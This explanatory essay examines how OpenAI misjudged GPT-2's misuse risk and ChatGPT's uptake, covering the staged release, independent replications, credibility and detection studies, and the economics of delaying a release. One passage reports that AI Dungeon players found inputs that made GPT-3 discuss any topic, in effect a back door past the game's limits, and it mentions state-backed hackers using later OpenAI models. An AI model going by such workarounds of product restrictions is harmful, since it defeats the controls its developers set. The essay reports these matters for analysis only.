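# AI developers misjudging the impact of their own releases: GPT-2, ChatGPT and after

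## What were the two releases, and what does it mean to misjudge one?

OpenAI, a San Francisco artificial intelligence company founded in 2015, seems to have misjudged two of its releases in opposite directions, overestimating the harm GPT-2 would do and underestimating how widely ChatGPT would be used. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version nine months later, writing that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". On 30 November 2022 it put ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and holds conversations, on a free web page as a "research preview", a trial for gathering feedback. ChatGPT became a mass product within weeks. It had a million sign-ups in five days and 100 million weekly users within a year, according to the Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명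 달성*. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

### What a language model is

Each program is built on a language model, a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers so that the words that actually come next in a huge body of example text get higher probabilities. The final values are the model's weights. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further for their own purposes.

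GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Web text includes questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a model that predicts it well also learns a little about answering questions and summarising. GPT-2 was still worse at these tasks than specialised systems. It stood out for its prose, which could stay coherent for a page or more, though not reliably. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

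A program that continues text does not necessarily do what someone asks. If a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well respond with more phrases like the request, Fortune (2022) reported. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this with further training. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 until the second model scored its answers highly.

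Raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, in a version with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data that had gone into GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out. ChatGPT was trained in nearly the same way. The main difference, as OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch, was that the human trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

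### Three ways of giving access

The most permissive way to release a model is to publish its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without telling the developer what they use it for. Within months of the release of the first GPT-2 files, Adam King had made the model available on a public website, TalktoTransformer.com, and DeepTabNine had used it to build a tool that completes programmers' code. OpenAI listed both in its six-month review of the release. If such a use turns out badly, the developer cannot recall the copies.

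When a developer offers a model through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's servers. A customer's software sends text to the server, which returns the model's continuation. The developer can watch what customers do, set conditions and cut people off. OpenAI (2020) gave this control as one of its reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of as a download, because it found the eventual uses hard to predict and could widen or narrow access as it learned. Its other reasons were revenue and the expense of running so large a model, which would have kept most smaller firms from using a download anyway.

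That control is incomplete. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that AI Dungeon, a video game, used GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players who found the right inputs could make it discuss any topic, which in effect gave them a back door to the whole model. The control is still useful. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using two of its later models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have kept running the models on their own machines.

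A free chat page also lets the developer keep the model's weights private. It is much like an API for the developer but quite different for the public, because visitors can use it without programming, an approved project or money. At its launch, ChatGPT required only an account.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

| Date | Model | What OpenAI made available |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | Weights of the smallest version (124 million parameters) |
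| May 2019 | GPT-2 | Weights of a medium version (355 million) |
| August 2019 | GPT-2 | Weights of a larger version (774 million) |
| 5 November 2019 | GPT-2 | Weights of the full version (1.5 billion) |
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 | API, for approved customers |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT | Default model on the API |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Free chat page |

OpenAI called the four GPT-2 steps a staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models one at a time, smallest first, and studies the effects before publishing the next. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the last step on the day it happened.

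OpenAI kept releasing models in the three years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. By September 2020 its API had drawn tens of thousands of applications, according to OpenAI (2020), and the company tested InstructGPT there for more than a year before making it the default. The model underlying ChatGPT, from a series that OpenAI labelled GPT-3.5, finished training in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. By then OpenAI called its general policy "iterative deployment", which means releasing one system after another and learning about safety from how people use them, and it presented ChatGPT as the latest step in that policy.

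### Capability, uptake and societal effect

OpenAI could misjudge a release in more than one way. It could be wrong about the model's capability, which is what the model can do when tested, regardless of who uses it. Capability can surprise even the people who build the model. In the figures Ganguli and colleagues collected on three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have concluded that this kind of model cannot add.

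Researchers disagree about how deep this unpredictability goes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) argues that a steep but smooth curve will look like a sudden jump when only five models cover an enormous range of sizes. The paper compared many more models and found smooth curves, and from systems weaker than GPT-3.5 it could predict how well GPT-4 would do on tests of multi-step tasks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) left open how far ahead such predictions can reach. Even long-range predictions cover only abilities that somebody has thought to test. People can type anything into a language model, so some of its abilities may stay unknown until a user discovers them.

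A model's test scores don't measure uptake, meaning how many people use a released system, how fast they adopt it, and what they use it for. OpenAI's best-known misjudgment of uptake was underestimating ChatGPT's, but it has also erred in the other direction. It had aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported from internal company data that ChatGPT was still just short of that in late July 2026. When OpenAI announced a billion active users on 31 July, the count included its other products, according to *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). A target is not quite a forecast, since companies set targets partly to push themselves. But by then OpenAI had three years of usage records, which it lacked for a product of this kind when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

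Societal effect is what changes in institutions, markets or public life because people use the system. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is a small example of misjudging it. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it then met hundreds of would-be abusers with a much wider range of aims, including spamming for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output because it expected propagandists to write long articles. A pilot study then found that the caps made little difference to rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

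Societal effect is the hardest of the three to check afterwards, so a developer can be wrong about it for years without finding out. A developer can rerun a test and count its users, but OpenAI's internal attempts to measure the social impact of its API "often raised more questions than answers".

The fear about GPT-2 concerned a societal effect, harm from misuse, while the surprise about ChatGPT was mainly about uptake. This makes the two cases look less like opposite errors on a single scale. One person could consistently expect that most people will not bother with a text generator and that a few of those who do will cause trouble with it.

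### Forecast, framing and decision

People also tend to confuse a developer's forecast, its framing and its release decision. The forecast is what the developer expects to happen, and it may stay private. The framing is what it tells the public. The release decision determines who gets access, how and when. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Take forecast and decision first. Suppose that a company can hold a model back for some months at a cost of 5 units, and that doing so would prevent a possible misuse that would cost 100. Holding back is then the better choice whenever the chance of that misuse is above 5 percent. Now suppose that the true chance is 10 percent and the company believes it is 50. Its forecast is badly wrong, its decision is right, and nine times out of ten the misuse would not have come anyway, so the caution will probably look foolish in hindsight.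 (The numbers are invented. OpenAI published none in 2019, which is part of why its forecast is hard to score.)

OpenAI did publish a list of malicious uses that it could "imagine", and admitted that it was not sure its decision was right. The list left out estimates of when the harms would arrive, at what scale and how severe they would be, all of which matter to such a decision. Jack Clark, one of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, later reflected that it is hard to justify present policy with imagined future risks because these things are hard to know, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Someone can predict the right harm and still be wrong by years about when it will arrive, and a decision to withhold a model for nine months depends heavily on that timing.

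The difference between a forecast and a decision also underlies a 2025 dispute about GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it then assumed that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and later led the company's policy research, replied that this assumption had played no part. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, just as its present policy recommends (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage is defending a decision, and the amount of misuse eventually found cannot by itself settle whether that decision was sound.

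The way a release is described can also differ from what its developer expects of it. With GPT-2, some of the difference arose outside the company. OpenAI called its decision an "experiment", but by November The Next Web was calling the model "too dangerous to release" in a headline. With ChatGPT, the difference appeared in the chief executive's own remarks. On launch day Sam Altman modestly described it as an "early demo of what's possible", yet he also expected talking to computers in ordinary language to become a very big deal, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The two remarks are consistent, since someone can think a product is rough and the technology behind it momentous, but neither is a forecast of how many people would sign up in the first week.

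## Why did OpenAI hold GPT-2 back, and was that reasonable at the time?

OpenAI held GPT-2 back because its staff feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text in bulk. Some of them also wanted to make caution a habit before anyone built a more dangerous model. Whether this was reasonable depends partly on how dangerous GPT-2 was and partly on how soon someone else could publish an equivalent model, since a delay protects nobody if one appears the next week. In 2019, quite a few people were in a position to try.

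### The announcement

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a blog post, a technical paper, the smallest version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training code and the collection of web pages used for training.

One widely quoted sample began with two human-written sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story as a news report and invented a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz to comment, but it also mistakenly gave the unicorns four horns. A good sample usually took a few tries, and OpenAI warned that the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. But people could steer its output. After further training on Amazon reviews, it could write a review for a given star rating and type of product.

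OpenAI named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People were already doing all of these by hand. OpenAI worried that a program would make them much cheaper, and therefore far more common.

The post is more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it might be wrong, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It claimed only that the policy would at first reduce the number of organisations able to do so, giving the field more time for discussion. It also promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months.

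OpenAI's post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, attributed it to the media coverage in an essay that year for the online AI magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. The press had some basis for the idea, since OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the model. But the headlines presented a tentative decision about when to release the model as a confident judgment that it was dangerous, and that version lasted. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) still describes OpenAI as "saying it was too risky" to publish its data and code.

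### How OpenAI reached the decision

In his Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reconstructed the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff, whom he quotes under pseudonyms. The idea of withholding research predated GPT-2. In early 2018, academics and OpenAI employees published a report on the malicious use of AI, in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said in its new charter that it expected to publish less as safety concerns grew.

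OpenAI staff played with GPT-2 throughout 2018 as it improved. A senior member of the company recalled describing it to people as "deep fakes for text" and asking whether that was a problem. Some answered that OpenAI shouldn't release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, the same person used it to generate fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted the results to colleagues, who became much more worried.

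OpenAI also had two motives that had little to do with what GPT-2 itself might do. The first was symbolic. The senior member told Shevlane that the field had to start changing its publication habits while doing so still looked like "a big joke", or it would not be ready five years later, when those habits mattered. The second was competition with Google, whose researchers published a post in January 2019 about a related model, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI staff concluded that Google was close behind and would not hold anything back, so they wanted to shape the discussion first.

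These recollections date from between 2019 and 2021 and come from people with a stake in how the story looked. But they fit what OpenAI wrote at the time, since the February post also presented the decision as a case study for other laboratories. They also show that OpenAI's staff had little evidence for their fear. They had striking samples, a fresh memory of disinformation in the 2016 election, and a general argument about misuse, but no study of how a propagandist or a spammer would use the program. This was a weak basis for predicting harm, though a better reason to want a few months to investigate.

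### The four stages

In February, OpenAI published one small model and withheld the rest, without a schedule for releasing them. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it put out the medium version.

Sources give slightly different sizes for the same GPT-2 models because OpenAI miscounted the parameters and later corrected the figures. OpenAI's May update to its original post lists the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Its full report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists them at 124, 355 and 774 million.

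When OpenAI released the medium model in May, it judged that model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and it believed that many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily different kinds of users could generate coherent text with each size, how much human work that took, how soon others would publish, and how much demand there was for harmless uses.

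In the same month it began to share the larger versions privately with outside researchers. By August it had four partners:

- Cornell University studied whether machine-written disinformation convinces people.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists could use the model.
- The University of Oregon studied its biases.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can detect its output.

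The partners' licence barred them from sharing the model or using it for anything else. Shevlane points out that everyone else, including most of the researchers who would normally have examined a new model, had to wait for the next public release.

The early findings gave OpenAI reasons to be careful. In one group of readers in the Cornell research, 72 percent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had first picked the better GPT-2 samples. Detection software was accurate in the low to mid-90 percent range, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 percent.

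The difference between 95 and 99.9 percent accuracy is larger than it looks. Suppose one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of both human and machine posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 human posts, so about five in six of its alarms are false. At 99.9 percent, it catches practically all the fakes and wrongly flags about ten human posts.

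OpenAI nevertheless released the 774-million version on 20 August. By then the company had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which weakened the case for waiting. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August version led it to reconsider.

By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and readers in a Cornell study had rated each version's credibility on a ten-point scale. The medium model got 6.07, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because any series of releases looks harmless if each one is compared only with the one before. The scores also measured the credibility of single texts, while the worry in February had been about volume.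 OpenAI said it also wanted to help people who were building detectors and to give later developers a full example of the process to study. The senior member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also played a part.

### The case against withholding

Many researchers objected from the start that the method was not new. GPT-2 was a larger version of a model the same team had published the year before. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now."

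The joke refers to perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. GPT-2 had lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.48 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the whole of a passage to predict its last word, it lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, compared with between 1 and 2 for people.

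Both sides could therefore cite a number. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who answered Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, relied on LAMBADA because OpenAI was worried about long, connected text. He acknowledged that nobody had published a LAMBADA perplexity for Transformer-XL, the closest rival, so some of GPT-2's apparent leap may only reflect the missing comparison.

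In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe, a McGill University doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, agreed that there was no new algorithm but still thought the result remarkable. He had spent part of 2016 searching the output of his own dialogue models for a single sentence that made sense in context. He wrote that if he had shown a colleague the unicorn story a day before the announcement, the colleague would not have believed that a machine wrote it.

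The defenders were right on this point, I think most readers would now agree, but it helped them less than they hoped.

An unoriginal algorithm can be just as useful to a spammer as an original one. But known methods are easy to copy, so the more ordinary GPT-2's design was, the less OpenAI could achieve by withholding the weights.

Zhang's main argument was that nobody had shown the danger to be real. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, so governments have to restrict access. Knowing about a trick does protect people, so the best defence is publicity. Stalin's censors could cut his enemies out of photographs because few people knew that photographs could lie, whereas Photoshop did little damage because everyone knew. Zhang also thought GPT-2's prose too incoherent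 to be of direct use to anyone malicious, and suspected that a silly opening about unicorns helped to hide the nonsense. (He had looked at the wrong page of raw samples, and added a correction saying that the right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen stories.)

Zelikman replied that deception often requires only a sentence or two of coherent text. He was thinking of astroturfing, or faking public support. During a dispute over American internet regulation, someone had flooded the regulator with comments that were easy to spot because they were nearly identical. GPT-2 could have worded each one differently. He also rejected the comparison with Photoshop. People who learn to distrust pictures can still tell each other things in words, but it is hard to see what they would rely on if they had to distrust words too. He considered possible remedies, including verified identities,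 small circles of trusted people and longer posts, and concluded that each had drawbacks or was easy to defeat.

His account of how the harm would work is plausible and more specific than anything in OpenAI's post, but neither writer had evidence in February 2019 that anyone was about to cause it. They were therefore disagreeing about who should bear the burden of proof. Lowe, who sympathised with OpenAI, said only that it was hard to tell whether GPT-2 deserved so much caution.

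The critics also argued that withholding the model was itself harmful. Researchers check each other's claims by running each other's models, and Zhang feared that other laboratories would withhold theirs too. Rowan Zellers, who led a project on machine-written news at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers need to study a text generator to build defences against it.

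Zelikman proposed giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract. OpenAI did something similar from May, but on a small scale. The two essays in The Gradient are closer on the release itself than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible if OpenAI committed to a date. Zelikman would probably have supported a fixed delay too, if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem within any particular period.

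The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated that replicating GPT-2 would cost roughly $50,000, though trial and error might double that (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*). OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 chips for a month. That meant renting ten eight-chip servers at about $5,300 each. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

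Howard saw a benefit in those months. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to warn the people affected before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that courtesy. But he also thought the most serious threat came from foreign governments, which could easily afford $100,000. Zelikman conceded the same point. Withholding the weights would therefore stop students, small firms and low-budget spammers for a while, but would barely hinder a state propaganda agency. OpenAI's list of misuses included both kinds of attacker but did not distinguish between them.

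### The replicators

Zellers's team was among the first to produce a comparable model. In late May 2019, after about two months' work, it published Grover, a text generator built to write fake news so the team could study how to detect it. A user gave it a headline and a web address, and it wrote a matching article. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team released its training code, smaller generators and detectors, but held back the largest generator, partly because other researchers had told Zellers they considered such models dangerous. When researchers emailed to ask for it, he looked up their names on Google before sending it. In September the team released it publicly because similar models were available by then.

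Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never used this type of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Through a programme for researchers, Google gave him the computing power for the training, which he valued at around $43,000. On 6 June Leahy announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

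OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once. Jack Clark, its head of policy, and two of the model's creators spent an hour explaining their concerns, and Leahy came away better informed but still inclined to publish. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the risks of very advanced AI, changed his mind. Shlegeris did not think that releasing GPT-2 would do much damage, but he argued that someone would eventually build a dangerous system, and that the field would then need an established custom of letting people take their time. Leahy agreed, and wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) that researchers should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule, even if their worries turn out to be wrong.

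He gave up very little by holding his copy back, because it did not work well. In an *Addendum* of 13 June he reported a LAMBADA perplexity of 109.47, against 8.63 for the original, and guessed that his model was less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. This is mixed evidence on how easy replication was. An undergraduate could obtain the hardware and write most of the code, but small differences in the training ruined the result. Zellers, who looked at the work, thought more data and another month would have fixed it.

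Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did replicate the full-size model. They put theirs online on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet released one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience with language models. They adapted Grover's published code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had done. They estimated the cost of one training run at about $50,000, the same as Howard's figure in February. According to Shevlane, their model did slightly worse on standard tests than the full GPT-2 and better than the version OpenAI had just released.

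They argued that publication changed little, because if two beginners could copy GPT-2, so could many other people. They also argued that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had sent technical questions to GPT-2's creators and received no reply, and they did not discuss their plans with OpenAI's policy staff. A conversation like Leahy's might have changed their minds.

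In September a team at Salesforce, a business software company, published a model slightly larger than GPT-2. A user could tell it what kind of text to write, including posts in the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Critics had argued that GPT-2 was harmless partly because nobody could control what it wrote, and the Salesforce model removed that reason.

OpenAI had counted on expense to keep the number of replicators down, but Google was willing to cover the expense and helped with the computing in all four projects. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company helped because it wanted researchers to publish large models that ran on its own chips, which competed with Nvidia's. The Brown project used about $500,000 worth of free computing over ten attempts.

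Several companies did follow OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a start-up known for sharing its models freely, declined to publish a larger version before OpenAI did. So did AI21 Labs in Israel, although it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but published only the code. Shevlane attributes this pattern to how the organisations work. Managers, lawyers and press officers can stop a company from publishing, while a university has little power to stop its students and rewards them for publishing. He judges that the staged release partly succeeded, keeping an equivalent model out of malicious hands for roughly four to seven months.

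### When a delay is worth its cost

The invented example in the previous section assumed that holding a model back would prevent the misuse altogether. Replication makes that assumption too generous, and a slightly fuller calculation allows for it. Let *p* be the chance of serious misuse, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that the delay averts, and *C* the cost of the delay to research and to legitimate users. Delay then pays if

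*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of serious misuse is 5 percent, that such misuse would do 100 units of harm, and that delaying the release would do 1 unit. The expected harm from misuse is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, so delaying is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a fifth of that. If others take a long time to catch up and the delay prevents 40 percent, it prevents 2 units of harm and does 1. If they catch up quickly and it prevents only 10 percent, it prevents 0.5 units and is not worthwhile. Two people who agreed on how dangerous GPT-2 was could therefore still disagree about withholding it, if they expected others to catch up at different speeds.

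Who the attackers are matters for the same reason. Suppose half of the expected loss would come from governments that can train their own copy. Delay does nothing about that half. If it prevents 40 percent of the rest, it prevents 20 percent overall and does exactly as much good as harm. Howard's point about foreign powers can therefore cancel the case for delay even if the model is harmful.

By Shlegeris's argument, withholding GPT-2 had a benefit if it made it easier to withhold a more dangerous model later, even if the delay averted little harm in 2019. In the example with quick replication, that precedent would need to be worth at least 0.5 to make up the difference. But nobody can measure such a benefit, and a developer could invoke it to justify withholding almost anything.

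Given what people knew in February 2019, a delay of a few months was reasonable, though not clearly better than publishing. Informed outsiders expected a copy within a month or two at the earliest, and the first good public copy took just over six months. That was a useful amount of time, and the drawbacks were modest. The case for waiting was much weaker after 22 August, when anyone could download the Brown model. OpenAI withheld its own model for another 75 days, which could have prevented very little harm, although by then the delay was also hindering researchers very little.

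The terms of the delay are harder to defend than the delay. OpenAI set no date in February, arranged no access for outside researchers until May, and never published an estimate of how long it expected to stay ahead. It could have set a fixed date and given researchers earlier access, as its critics and some of its defenders suggested, without losing much of the protection it hoped for.

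## Did the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 arrive?

The harms OpenAI feared mostly did not arrive with GPT-2. OpenAI looked for misuse for nine months and found people discussing it but hardly anyone doing it. The harms came later, with much stronger models, and by 2024 they had been milder than the company feared. So OpenAI seems to have been wrong mainly about timing and severity. But the scarcity of misuse in 2019 is weaker evidence for this than people often assume, because the model OpenAI worried about most was unavailable for most of that year.

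### Who was OpenAI watching?

OpenAI's final report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorts possible misusers into three groups by skill and resources. The least skilled are people with little money or technical knowledge, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. Next are competent programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for filling the web with spam. The most capable are organised groups with long-term aims, including those that work for governments.

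OpenAI monitored public online forums, where people sometimes coordinate harassment and disinformation. After the February announcement, it saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but this had declined by the time it released the medium model in May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they had the means or plans to do anything serious. It thought the press coverage had prompted their interest. If so, OpenAI's warning about misuse had drawn some potential misusers to the model, although not very capable ones.

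Spammers were a more plausible worry, since they need large amounts of text and don't need it to be good. In its November post, OpenAI said it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

OpenAI's monitoring of online forums was best at finding the people least able to do harm. It was close to useless for detecting misuse by state agencies, which have no reason to post their plans. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models, but it had no good way to find out whether misuse followed.

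### Did readers believe GPT-2?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, the Cornell researchers who had early access to the larger models, tested whether GPT-2 could write a convincing news story. They gave it the first sentence or two of a New York Times article about North Korea and had it write the rest. Then they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether the story was credible.

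According to *Release Strategies*, about 66 percent of readers found selected stories from the medium model credible. About 75 percent found selected stories from the two larger models credible, a rate statistically similar to that for real articles. The results were uneven, and one story by the 774-million-parameter version scored higher than both the real article and the stories by the full model.

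Some of this unevenness is probably chance. In the first round, each version of the story went to 125 people. If 75 percent of a group that size call a story credible, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a 9-point gap between two such groups could easily be noise. The surveys are good evidence that many readers will accept GPT-2's better stories, but they don't reliably measure how much better the larger models were at fooling people.

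A follow-up study was closer to what OpenAI feared, because nobody picked out the best samples. A program generated the stories, as a propagandist working in bulk would have to do, and about 200 people rated each model's output. OpenAI cited this study's closely spaced scores when it released the full version of GPT-2.

Kreps and McCain also looked at why the scores were so close. Their credibility score combined separate ratings for clarity, accuracy and believability. Larger models did better on accuracy, but the models differed less on clarity and believability, and believability mattered more to readers. People who noticed a mistake often explained it away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

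This finding means that the medium model, which anyone could download from May, was already nearly as good at producing a believable story as the model OpenAI was still withholding. Either OpenAI had already released most of the dangerous capability, or the quality of the prose was not what was holding propagandists back. The lack of visible misuse after May is weak evidence for the second explanation.

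Believing a story is also different from changing one's mind because of it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2022), in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, reported three experiments on GPT-2's news stories, including whether they could shift opinions on foreign policy. Readers were largely unable to tell machine-written stories from human ones, but reading them did little to change their policy views. (Brundage worked at OpenAI, so this was not a fully independent test, but the result hardly flatters the company's original fear.)

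That weakens the case that one fake article would do much political damage. It doesn't show what would happen to someone who saw hundreds of them, or the same claim from what looked like hundreds of people. It also has little bearing on phishing, where the sender wants a click or a password rather than a change of opinion.

### Extremist text and the problem of detection

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI took this to show that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 for their own purposes.

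The experiment showed that researchers could use GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, but OpenAI reported no extremist group that had done so. Such a group would also have needed a reason to use the model, since extremists already had people willing to write for them. The study did not measure whether machine-written propaganda would win over anyone whom existing propaganda had not.

This kind of misuse could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI built a detector by training the language model RoBERTa to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It was right about 95 percent of the time, which is too inaccurate to use alone, as the earlier example of a website with mostly human posts showed. OpenAI said the detector would need support from human judgment and from information about the accounts and messages involved. Accuracy also depended heavily on the settings used to generate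 text, which a forger could change, and larger models' writing was harder to detect.

The Middlebury group found that detectors did poorly on its synthetic propaganda but could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a text generator. That helps an investigator who already has a suspect, but it is much less useful for finding misuse somewhere on the internet. OpenAI would have needed to do the latter before it could conclude from a lack of reports that no misuse was happening.

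### How much did the silence prove?

On the day it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its search therefore covered no time in which the public could download that model from OpenAI. The 774-million-parameter version had been out for 77 of the 264 days since the announcement, and the Brown students' copy of the full-size model for 75. Before then, only weaker versions were public.

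Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose someone began with a 30 percent probability that GPT-2 was dangerous, in the sense that free access to the full model would lead to serious misuse. Suppose also that, if it was dangerous, there was still a 60 percent chance of seeing no misuse by November, given the short exposure and the hidden attackers. If it was harmless, the chance of seeing none was 95 percent, which leaves some room for a false alarm. The revised probability is then

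(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 0.21.

After nine months without visible misuse, this person should have lowered their estimate of the risk from 30 percent to 21 percent. That is a real drop, but someone worried by a 30 percent risk would probably still worry about a 21 percent one.

The answer depends mostly on how likely observers were to catch any misuse. If the full model had been public throughout and a dangerous model would have gone unnoticed only 10 percent of the time, the same lack of detected misuse would have cut the probability that the model was dangerous from 30 percent to about 4 percent. If observers had a 90 percent chance of missing misuse by state agencies, the probability would fall only from 30 to 29 percent. Confirmed misuse would have raised it from 30 to about 77 percent, so the search was much better able to reveal danger than to rule it out.

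OpenAI qualified its finding, admitting that it could not be aware of every threat and that determined people could copy the model without waiting for a release. The delay in releasing the full model may also have prevented some misuse, whose absence could then be mistaken for evidence that the delay had been unnecessary.

The years after November 2019 are a better test, since anyone could then run the full model and a large campaign had time to come to light. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the release turned out to do "nothing". That is a reasonable summary of the visible effects, but GPT-2 soon became obsolete. Someone planning a disinformation campaign in 2023 would have had no reason to choose it, so the lack of visible harm in later years is partly due to the arrival of better tools.

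### What OpenAI found when it could watch

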